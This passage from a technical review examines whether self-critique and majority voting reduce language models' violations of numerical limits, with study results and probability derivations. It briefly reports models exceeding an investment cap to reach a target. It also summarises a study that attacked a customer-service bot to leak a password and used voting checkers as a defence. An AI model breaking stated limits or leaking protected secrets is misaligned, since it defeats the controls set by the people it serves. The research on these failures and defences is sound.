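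- **Blocksworld:** rearrange stacks of blocks using only permitted moves.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of problem with the names of the moves disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, checked it and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's check with a program that always gives the right verdict. For the results in the table below, this program marked wrong answers as wrong without explaining why.

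| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | GPT-4's false acceptance | GPT-4's false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution. It then kept trying until the rounds ran out, and its answers got worse. Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 was reasonably good at recognising correct plans.

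The Game of 24 comes closest to a numerical constraint, because the result either equals the target or doesn't. GPT-4 judged proposed solutions correctly 87% of the time, but 95% of its own first attempts were wrong. If it made checking errors at the same rates on those attempts, the redrawing formula implies that about 71% of the answers it accepted would still be wrong.

When Stechly and colleagues showed GPT-4 expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct. It must have rejected some answers after calculating them correctly, so not all of its errors were arithmetical.

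### Can the model fix a violation once it knows about it?

Ferraz and colleagues give a fairly direct estimate of how often a model can fix violations that are pointed out to it. In one version of DeCRIM on IFEval, they used the test set's own checking program as the critic, so Mistral was always told which constraints it had broken. The share of answers with a violation fell from 39.9% to 19.6% over up to eight rounds. Mistral therefore fixed only about half of its non-compliant answers, even with essentially perfect detection. A larger model would probably do better.

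*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested whether eight stronger models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could correct their failed answers. Each model had to write four new trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test whether people think past their first intuition. Each question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published item. A panel of three of the eight models judged every question. The model being tested was then told which of its questions had failed, and it had to explain what had gone wrong, write advice for itself and try again.

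The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, as the models replaced about 27% of the failed questions with valid ones. Of the retries that failed, 85% failed for the same kind of reason as before. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance would produce about 75%, since a few kinds of failure were very common. For example, models often copied another published question after being told that they had copied the first one.

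Self-critique may account for only part of the gain, because some of it came from having a second attempt. Telling the model to replace the failed questions, without any advice, worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Only the third kind, a full explanation of the failure, did clearly better.

Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about debates, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after a debate that used nine responses and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine responses. They recommend comparing any form of self-critique with a vote that uses the same number of responses.

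### Where self-critique works

More recent studies have found large gains without outside feedback. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, then checked and revised it for up to ten rounds. A separate program scored the final plan but gave the model no feedback.

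On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised the share of correct plans from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each plan raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached when a program checked its plans. On a set of delivery-planning problems, self-critique raised accuracy from 60.7% to 93.2%. The gains were smaller on harder problems, such as larger deliveries (18.9% to 32.8%). On Blocksworld, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved by more than 20 points, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve.

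The check in these experiments was much more detailed than a general request to look for mistakes. For each move in the plan, the prompt told the model to do three things:

1. Find the conditions that the rules set for the move.
2. Check whether they hold.
3. Apply the move and write out where all the blocks are now.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of this prompt to see which ones mattered. They used 1,000 slightly harder problems, on which the model started at about 56%.

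| Checking prompt | Correct plans after self-critique | Model calls in total |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules of the domain | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three steps | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| General request to evaluate the plan | 57.5% | 3,400 |

Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the model was given only the general request. The number of calls also fell by almost half because the model stopped as soon as it judged a plan correct, apparently accepting bad plans after a superficial check. Even with the full prompt, false acceptance was the most common error and false rejections were very rare, which helps explain why voting on the verdict worked. Two verdicts, with a tie counted as a rejection, did almost as well as five (84.5% against 84.6%).

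*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that differ in how easy they are to check. One was satisfiability (SAT), in which the model assigns true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but simple to check, because the formula consists of short clauses that the model can check one at a time. Another was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions whose answers are hard to check without the relevant knowledge.

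The study reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. These figures are enough to calculate the formula's two products, d·r (the share of wrong answers the model fixed) and f·b (the share of right answers it spoiled).

| Model | SAT: fixed | SAT: spoiled | Exam: fixed | Exam: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
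| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their wrong answers and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On the exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their exam scores still rose slightly because most of their first answers were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, went from 11.0% to 13.5%.

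The overall score can therefore improve even when the check is very poor. Suppose a model breaks a spending cap in 10% of its orders. One round of self-critique would lower that to 2.6% at Haiku's rates on SAT, but raise it to about 78% at its rates on the exam. Neither task is much like a spending cap, but the difference shows why a developer should measure separately how often the check fixes violations and how often it introduces them.

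### What separates the gains from the losses

The positive results come from tasks in which the model can break the check into small steps and write down the result of each. Bohnet and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, since most of the gain disappeared when they changed only the checking prompt. Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern across varied reasoning tasks, with larger gains on those that two other models rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

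However, a model may fail to check an answer even when the check is simple in principle. Checking a graph colouring only requires going through the connections one by one, but GPT-4 often cited connections that did not exist. Older or smaller models are less likely to carry out such steps accurately, which probably explains some of the disagreement between the studies. On Blocksworld, self-critique raised GPT-4's score by 15 points in Stechly and colleagues' experiments and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 36 points in Bohnet and colleagues', although the prompts also differed.

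The starting violation rate also matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about half of the Blocksworld problems wrong at first, so it had many errors to fix. The best models in the tests by Ling and colleagues broke numerical limits in only about 3% of their actions. At that rate, a model that fixes half of its violations (d·r = 50%) still ends up with more violations than it started with if false alarms lead it to spoil more than about 1.5% of its compliant answers.

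### Why numerical limits are a special case

Code can easily check a word count, but a model checking its own answer has to count the words again, which is often what it got wrong the first time. A model that can't tell 190 words from 210 will miss many violations of a 200-word cap and wrongly flag many answers just below it.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, compared models and code as checkers. They wanted a reliable training signal for instruction following, but the comparison applies equally to self-critique. The checker was given two responses to the same prompt and had to pick the one that followed the instructions better. When the worse response broke only a "hard" constraint on length, format or keywords, automatically generated code picked the right response in 60.6% of pairs, the reasoning model QwQ-32B in 31.5%, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 19.7%.

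Guessing would give 50%, so the models' low scores probably include many ties in which they passed or failed both responses. They would still be poor critics, because a critic that can't distinguish the two responses can't identify which one to revise. QwQ-32B did particularly badly on length and keyword constraints, which Peng and colleagues suggest may be due to a general weakness in counting. The ranking reversed for constraints on style and content, where QwQ-32B scored 48.1% and code scored 13.2%.

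Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, built a self-critique system to work around this weakness. Preliminary experiments showed that models become inaccurate when they have to count many characters, so Park had a program count them and give the total to the model, which only decided whether it fell within the stated range. The model still counted small numbers of items, such as bullet points or keywords, by itself. The system is therefore not pure self-critique, since a program does the counting that the model does badly.

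Park also found that checking several constraints together is less reliable than checking them separately. The system could extract a usable score from only 52.7% of evaluations when one prompt covered all the constraints, compared with 97.3% when each had its own prompt.

A revision can also easily break a length limit. When Park let the model rewrite its whole answer, the new version often violated constraints that the old one had met, so he had it change only the faulty parts. But even a small change can break a length limit. Adding a sentence to fix the tone of a 195-word answer will probably push it over a 200-word cap. In the formula, b is high for any answer close to the limit, whatever the reason for the revision.

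A limit on a sum should be easier for a model to check than a word count, because the model can write out the calculation. For the $500 cap, a prompt modeled on the detailed Blocksworld one would ask the model to list the price and quantity on each line, multiply them, add up the results and compare the total with 500. A general question such as "Is this order within budget?" is more likely to produce the superficial check that failed in the planning experiments. These studies did not test a step-by-step prompt on spending caps, but recent models usually get this kind of arithmetic right.

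The check will still miss some errors. If the draft contains a wrong total, the model may reuse it instead of adding up the lines again. It may also misread a number the same way twice. Asking for the calculation in a fresh conversation that leaves out the draft's total would avoid the first problem but not the second.

When a violation comes from a competing goal, detecting it may not be enough to correct it. In tests by Ling and colleagues, the models that exceeded an investment cap to reach a target did not do so when asked outright, so a direct question about the cap might be enough for them to detect the violation. But if no permitted trade can meet the target, the model has to give up the target to comply, and a revision prompt that repeats the original goal recreates the same conflict.

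## Does majority voting over samples reduce violations?

Majority voting lowers the violation rate when the model's most common answer meets the limit, and raises it when that answer breaks the limit. The vote selects the most common answer without checking it against the limit. Nearly all experiments on voting use maths or multiple-choice questions, so much of the argument for or against using it with numerical limits relies on calculation rather than experiments.

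### When a vote helps

Suppose the purchase-order assistant chooses between two preset orders, one for $480 and one for $600, and the cap is still $500. The system samples the choice several times and places the order with more votes. If each sample independently picks the $600 order with probability v, a vote of n samples (n odd) breaks the cap with probability

V = Σ C(n, i) · vⁱ · (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from (n + 1)/2 to n

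where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i samples out of n.

| Violation rate of one sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.997% |

If single samples violate the constraint 10% of the time, a majority vote over five samples removes more than 90% of the violations. At a 60% violation rate, voting raises the rate, and adding samples raises it further. GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the investment cap 92% of the time in Ling and colleagues' tests. If every trade carried that same risk, a vote of five would exceed the cap 99.5% of the time.

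Majority votes converge slowly when a model picks one answer only slightly more than half the time. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, its majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that picks the $600 order 60% of the time will break the cap in about 90% of 40-sample votes.

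The vote can also discard compliant answers that are among the samples. At a 60% violation rate, five samples include at least one vote for the $480 order 92% of the time, but that order wins only 32% of the time. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness in question answering, where the right answer is often among the samples but loses the vote. They trained a small program to rank the candidates instead, and on one set of factual questions, ranking 18 samples worked better than a plain vote over 99. The ranking uses features such as how common an answer is and how coherent its reasoning looks. None of these features would show that an order costs too much.

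With more than two possible answers, the vote can break the cap even when most drafts comply. Suppose the assistant orders desk lamps at $120 each and the system votes on the quantity. The model proposes two lamps in 20% of drafts, three in 20%, four in 25% and five in 35%. Only the five-lamp order costs more than the $500 cap, so 35% of drafts break it. But five is the most common answer, so a vote over many drafts will almost always choose it.

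Voting can also select a compliant answer when most samples violate the constraint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, points out that a vote can find the right answer even if only 30% of samples contain it, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of drafts propose four lamps and the rest divide evenly among five, six, seven, eight and nine, four wins the vote even though 70% of drafts exceed the cap.

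Majority voting usually suits maths questions because correct samples agree on the one right answer. A spending cap usually allows many compliant answers, which split the compliant vote. A developer could group all the compliant answers before counting, but that requires checking each one against the cap, and a system that can do that could return a compliant answer without voting.

### How votes behave in practice

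The calculation above assumes that samples are independent and that every prompt carries the same risk. Neither assumption holds for real models. Experiments give some idea of how much this matters, although none of the experiments in this part involves a numerical limit.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested majority voting on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Eight models answered the questions with no supporting text, with a helpful text that contained one distracting sentence, and with passages retrieved from a medical website. The researchers compared each model's greedy answer with a vote over 20 samples (fewer for two models).

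Averaged over the models, majority voting changed accuracy and error rates by no more than one percentage point in any condition. Without supporting text, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and the share of answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. With the helpful text, that share stayed at 2.8%.

The likely reason is that the samples rarely disagreed. Wind and colleagues measured agreement on a scale that reaches 100% when every sample picks the same option, and the averages ranged from 94.6% to 99.2%. If all 20 samples agree, the vote returns the same answer as any one of them.

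Combining different models did not remove the problem. When three models voted without supporting text, all three picked the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. The average error rate across all 34 models in the study was 26.5%. If three models with that error rate made independent errors, all three would be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and they would not always choose the same wrong option.

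Voting can also reduce accuracy on many prompts while raising the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times each, then compared the accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each question. The vote was less accurate on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points.

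This is what we would expect from the table of votes when a model's most common answer is usually wrong. The questions were very hard for these models, and Llama scored little better than chance, so voting would probably do less harm on tasks that a model usually gets right. With a spending cap, voting could similarly lower the average violation rate but break the cap nearly every time on one group of prompts, which the average alone would not show.

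Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, found similarly mixed results when voting over only five samples. They tested two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, each at two levels of numerical precision, on school and competition maths. Voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts, and a wrong greedy answer with a correct one on 4% to 12.5%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and test, and fell by 3 points in the other.

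In 80% to 90% of the cases where majority voting turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A developer could therefore accept an answer only if enough samples agree, and use a fallback otherwise.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested voting on agents that answer questions over several steps. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. A stricter rule, answering only when all three runs agreed, raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the system then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The study attributes the weak effect of voting to early mistakes that commit a run to the wrong path, so different runs often reach the same wrong answer.

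Requiring agreement does not change which answer the model gives most often, however. Suppose the purchasing system places one of the two preset orders only if all three samples agree. At a 10% violation rate, the samples agree 73% of the time, and 0.14% of the orders placed exceed the cap. At a 60% violation rate, they agree 28% of the time, and 77% of the orders placed exceed it.

In another refinement, Taubenfeld and colleagues asked the model to rate each of its own answers and weighted the votes by its confidence. In tests with nine models on four sets of reasoning questions, a weighted vote over 10 samples, using their best measure of confidence, matched a plain vote over about 19.

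Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the model tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. A model that is 95% confident on every easy question and 5% confident on every hard one may be perfectly calibrated, but all its votes on a given question carry the same weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, and their best measure gave the right one the higher confidence 62.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Bahuguna's measure, based on how much more probable the chosen option was than the next best, did not separate right from wrong samples within a question. With a spending cap, confidence would be informative only if the model added up the order when rating it, which amounts to self-critique.

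### Answers with several parts

Two complete purchase orders seldom match, so a developer may be tempted to vote on each item separately. This can break a cap that every draft respected. Take three items, A, B and C, that cost $250 each, and three drafts:

| Draft | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | $500 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | $500 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | $500 |
| Item-by-item majority | yes | yes | yes | $750 |

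Each item appears in two of the three drafts, so each wins its vote and the system buys all three items for $750. Every draft complies, so the violation comes from combining them rather than from an error by the model.

When every draft is within the cap, the combined order can exceed it only by a limited amount. With three drafts, every item in the final order must appear in at least two of them. The three drafts together cost at most $1,500, so the chosen items cost at most $750, which makes the example above the worst case for three drafts. For any larger number of drafts, the same argument shows that the combined order costs less than twice the cap.

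Keeping only the items that appear in every draft would avoid the problem, because the result would be part of each compliant draft and could not cost more than any of them. But in this example the order would be empty, and in general it could violate a minimum, such as a required number of items.

Averaging is safer when the parts are amounts that can take any value. Suppose an assistant divides a $5,000 budget among several departments and the system averages K such plans. If plan k gives department j the amount xₖⱼ, the average plan costs

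(1/K) Σₖ Σⱼ xₖⱼ

which is the average of the K totals. If no plan exceeds $5,000, their average cannot exceed it either. The same holds for any limit on a weighted sum of the amounts, including floors and ranges. The average can even comply when one plan is over budget, provided that the others are far enough below it.

This does not hold for amounts that must be whole numbers. Averaging the three drafts in the table gives two-thirds of each item at a total of $500, and rounding to whole items gives the $750 order again. Averaging can also break a limit on the number of parts, since three plans that each fund two departments can average to a plan that funds three.

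*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a case where voting on parts makes sense. The method samples several corrected versions of a text from one model and keeps only the edits that recur in many of them. It assumes that necessary corrections, such as adding a missing article, recur more often than optional rewording. That is a reasonable way to avoid needless edits, but it would not enforce a stated maximum number of edits. If three versions each made two edits in the pattern of the table, the combined text would contain three edits.

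*Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neither plain voting nor extensions of it that rely only on a language model are suited to outputs whose parts must satisfy constraints together.

### Free text

Majority voting usually can't pick a winner among free-text samples. Five summaries of the same report will almost certainly all differ, so each gets one vote. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) therefore marks ordinary self-consistency as not applicable on its long-answer tasks.

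Majority voting can be adapted to free-form text by selecting the draft closest in meaning to the others. However, similarity in meaning is a poor guide to length. The most typical summary could still have 210 words when the limit is 200, so there is no strong reason to expect fewer violations than from a single draft.

Another option is to merge the drafts. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) combines the segments on which several samples agree into a new answer. This can improve the content, but the merged text can exceed a length limit even if every draft met it. If three compliant drafts each cover different points, a version that keeps all the good ones may well be too long.

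A system could also count the words in each of five drafts and return the draft with the median count. That draft exceeds the 200-word cap exactly when at least three of the five do, so the figures for a vote of five apply again. But a system that can count words can also check each draft against the cap and return any that complies.

### Votes on the verdict

Majority voting can take the limit into account if the samples are checks of whether a draft complies, rather than candidate answers. Taking the majority result of several checks may cancel out some of the errors of a single self-check.

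In the earlier example, a single checker accepted 40% of the orders over the cap and 95% of the compliant ones, which left 4.5% of accepted orders over the cap. Suppose three such checkers must all approve an order. If their errors are independent, they accept 6.4 of the 100 orders over the cap (0.4³) and about 772 of the 900 compliant ones (0.95³). The violation rate among accepted orders falls to about 0.8%.

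The results depend heavily on the rule for combining the verdicts. If two approvals out of three are enough, 35 of the orders over the cap pass, and the violation rate falls only to 3.8%. Requiring all three approvals makes the system discard and redraw more drafts, about 22% of them, and most of those are compliant.

Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, proposed the general form of this scheme. One model drafts an answer, n checkers vote on it, and the system draws a new answer if at least k of them disapprove. If a checker approves an answer with probability a, the chance that the answer survives is

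p(a) = Σ C(n, i) · (1 − a)ⁱ · aⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1

The redrawing formula for a single checker then gives the share of returned answers that are bad, with p(a) replacing a, the rate at which the checker accepts bad answers, and p(c) replacing c, the rate at which it accepts good ones. When k = 1, every checker must approve an answer, as in the purchase-order example. The formula assumes that the checkers err independently and that all bad answers are equally easy to catch.

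Watts and Sokol tested the scheme on a secrecy rule rather than a numerical limit. A customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had instructions not to reveal a password, and they attacked it with a prompt that often succeeded. The bot leaked information in 11 of 50 answers (v = 22%). A checker judged each answer 50 times, approving leaking answers 18.4% of the time and safe ones 95.3% of the time.

From these figures, the formula predicts that 2.2% of returned answers would leak information with six checkers and a threshold of four disapprovals. Watts and Sokol also estimated this rate without assuming that all leaks are equally easy to catch, and got 4.2%. This estimate gives each of the 50 trial answers its own approval rate, so answers whose leaks the checkers miss more often make up more of those returned.

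They then ran the system until it had returned 1,000 answers, of which 32 (3.2%) leaked information. The checkers rejected another 137 answers, only one of them wrongly. By Watts and Sokol's cost figures, each returned answer cost about 11 times as much as an unchecked one.

The measured rate lies between the two predictions, but the checkers did worse than this suggests. They let through 32 of the bot's 168 leaking answers, or 19%, while the first estimate implied 8% and the second about 16%. The final rate stayed below 4.2% because the bot leaked in about 15% of its answers in this run instead of 22%.

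Watts and Sokol also extrapolate to much larger numbers of checkers, estimating that the failure rate could fall to one in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked answer with the first method, or about 160 times with the second. Both figures depend on a sample of 11 leaking answers, which is far too small to rule out a rare kind of leak that checkers almost always approve. If 1% of leaks were of that kind, the failure rate could not fall below about 0.3% however many checkers voted.

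Shared errors weaken the check in the purchase-order example. Suppose every checker accepts 20 of the 100 orders over the cap, perhaps because the draft states a wrong total that they all copy. A checker accepts each of the other 80 with a probability of 25%, so the overall rate of false acceptance is still 40%. Three unanimous checkers then leave a violation rate of 2.7% instead of 0.8%. Ten unanimous checkers leave 3.6%, because they accept the same 20 bad orders but reject many more compliant ones.

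Experiments on tasks without numerical limits confirm that voting over repeated verdicts can help. In the planning experiments by Bohnet and colleagues, voting on the verdict improved the result of self-critique by about 5 percentage points but used more than twice as many model calls. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested how well models find errors in maths solutions, and majority voting over repeated judgements raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 54.5 to 60.9 out of 100. Both gains are much smaller than they would be if the errors were independent, which suggests that a model often repeats its mistakes when it rechecks the same text.

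### Voting compared with self-critique

No published study appears to compare majority voting and self-critique on the same numerical limits. The closest evidence comes from maths questions and from IFEval, which is only partly numerical.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared majority voting with reflection on maths questions, using three open models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He counted every token each method generated, including critiques and discarded drafts, and estimated how accurate a plain vote would be with the same number of tokens.

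No method reliably beat majority voting in any of 36 comparisons. Majority voting did better in all 18 comparisons with methods in which a model inspects its own output, although only two of those differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the largest model, Self-Refine and an always-revise version of another self-critique method scored 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points below majority voting.

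Mirzaei also separated the effect of sampling from that of selection. He drew eight samples and either took the most common answer or asked the model to pick the best. On the two sets of questions, voting was more accurate by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points with the largest, which is too little to distinguish from chance. These models are much weaker than current ones, and the narrowing gap suggests that stronger models may choose as well as a vote does. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared voting with self-critique on a smaller scale, using competition maths problems, and found that neither was consistently better.

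Song, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ProgCo*, compared majority voting with Self-Refine on school maths. A vote over ten samples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.5% to 84.5%, while three rounds of Self-Refine left it almost unchanged at 76.4%. In their IFEval results, they recorded the vote as not applicable.

Two substitutes for majority voting made GPT-3.5 worse at following instructions on IFEval. In one, the model compared several samples and selected a response. In the other, it reflected on the samples and wrote a final response. With a single response, GPT-3.5 followed every instruction on 58.2% of prompts. Both methods lowered that share, one of them to 42.0% with three samples.

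Self-critique did better on these prompts, but the results depended on how the model checked its work. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of fully compliant responses after up to three rounds.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request to reflect and revise | −8.5 | −3.0 | +1.3 |
| Self-Refine | +2.6 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| ProgCo | +4.1 | +4.8 | +4.8 |

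In ProgCo, Song and colleagues' own method, the model writes a checking program for the request without seeing its draft, then works through the program step by step itself. This resembles the detailed checks that helped in planning problems, and it again gave larger gains than a general request to reflect. But the model still does its own counting. When Song and colleagues let GPT-4o use real code for numerical operations, the share of fully compliant responses rose another 3.5 points, to 91.3%, which they attribute partly to more precise feedback on word counts.

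## Why do some violations remain however many samples are drawn?

Even when the average violation rate is modest, most violations can come from a few requests on which the model breaks the limit most of the time. Drawing more samples does little to remove these violations.

### The same average, a different result

Suppose the purchase-order assistant again chooses between a $480 order and a $600 one, with a cap of $500, and 10% of its single choices exceed the cap. This time the requests differ in difficulty. On 90% of them the assistant picks the $600 order 2% of the time, and on the other 10%, perhaps because one supplier's price list is confusing, it does so 82% of the time. The average is still 10%:

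0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%

The table compares this mix with the case in which every request carries the same 10% risk.

| Samples in the vote | Every request at 10% | Mix: average | Mix: hard requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 9.3% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 9.6% | 96% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 9.8% | 98% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 10.0% | 99.8% |

A vote of five removes more than 90% of the violations when every request carries the same risk, but only about 4% in the mix of easy and hard requests. In the mix, the vote nearly eliminates violations on the easy requests but makes them more frequent on the hard ones. With more samples, the violation rate approaches 0% on the easy requests and 100% on the hard ones, so the average returns to 10%. The average rate for single drafts therefore isn't enough to predict how much a vote will help.

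Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, appear to have been the first to show that voting can get worse with more calls. They gave GPT-3.5 four sets of multiple-choice questions on physics, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and fact-checking. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. The same happened when the model filtered out answers it judged wrong before the vote.

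Their explanation is the one in the table. They call a question easy if a vote over unlimited samples would get it right, and hard otherwise. In one of their hard examples, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and the same wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote always chose the wrong one.

For two possible answers and two levels of difficulty, Chen and colleagues also derive the best number of calls in the case where accuracy rises before it falls:

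K* = 2 · ln[ (α / (1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

where α is the share of easy requests, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that one sample is right on an easy and a hard request. The mix above has α = 0.9, p₁ = 0.98 and p₂ = 0.18, which gives K* ≈ 2.6. The nearest odd number is three, which is also the lowest point in the table.

### Measuring the rate for each prompt

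A test that draws one sample per prompt can't distinguish the two cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single sample gives each prompt a failure rate of either 0 or 1, so only the average across prompts is meaningful.

Two samples per request can help distinguish a uniform risk from a mix of easy and hard requests. If every request has a 10% risk, both samples exceed the cap on 1% of requests, whereas in the mix they do so on 6.8%. With five samples, a developer can identify most of the hard requests individually, because 96% of them will have at least three violations, compared with about one in 13,000 of the easy ones.

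When a prompt rarely produces a failure, it takes far more samples to find one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, a task without numerical limits. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of unsafe answers barely changed between 5 samples per prompt (7.50%) and 150 (7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Some of that increase may be grading error, because the automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of answers and a single false alarm in 150 samples is enough to count a prompt as failing.

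The most relevant evidence on a numerical rule comes from *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a study of word associations. Eight models had to pick exactly two words from a list, without using the cue word. A program checked each answer, and if it broke a rule, the model received a prompt that restated the rules and then up to five more tries at temperature 0.5.

Repeated attempts raised compliance to between 96.3% and 99.0% for seven of the models, but Mistral 7B improved only from 81.8% to 86.8%. If every item had had the same 18.2% chance of failing on each attempt, fewer than one in 100,000 would have failed all seven. Instead, nearly three-quarters of the items that failed at first were still failing at the end. Mistral's failures must have been concentrated on items it got wrong almost every time.

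### Errors that a model repeats

Researchers have studied such errors mostly in questions with one right answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and fewer errors would probably have met this definition at a higher temperature.

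On general-knowledge and science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did. They made about as many self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, or slightly more. The comparison covered nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. If numerical limits follow the same pattern, a larger model will violate them less often, but repeated sampling will remove a smaller share of the violations that remain.

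Written reasoning seems to have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight samples per problem on five sets of maths and multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%.

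Reasoning still helped overall. On average, it cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14%, but the errors that remained were more likely to repeat. Weighting votes by confidence did not solve this. Althoubi found that none of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

Strong agreement between samples can therefore be misleading. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. In 77% of the results on graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results.

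For 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a strong majority answer but few correct samples. Each question had only two or three testers on average, but the repeated errors suggest that modest changes in wording often don't fix this kind of error. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and these prompts did not ask it to reason before answering. Asking its smaller version to reason first cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

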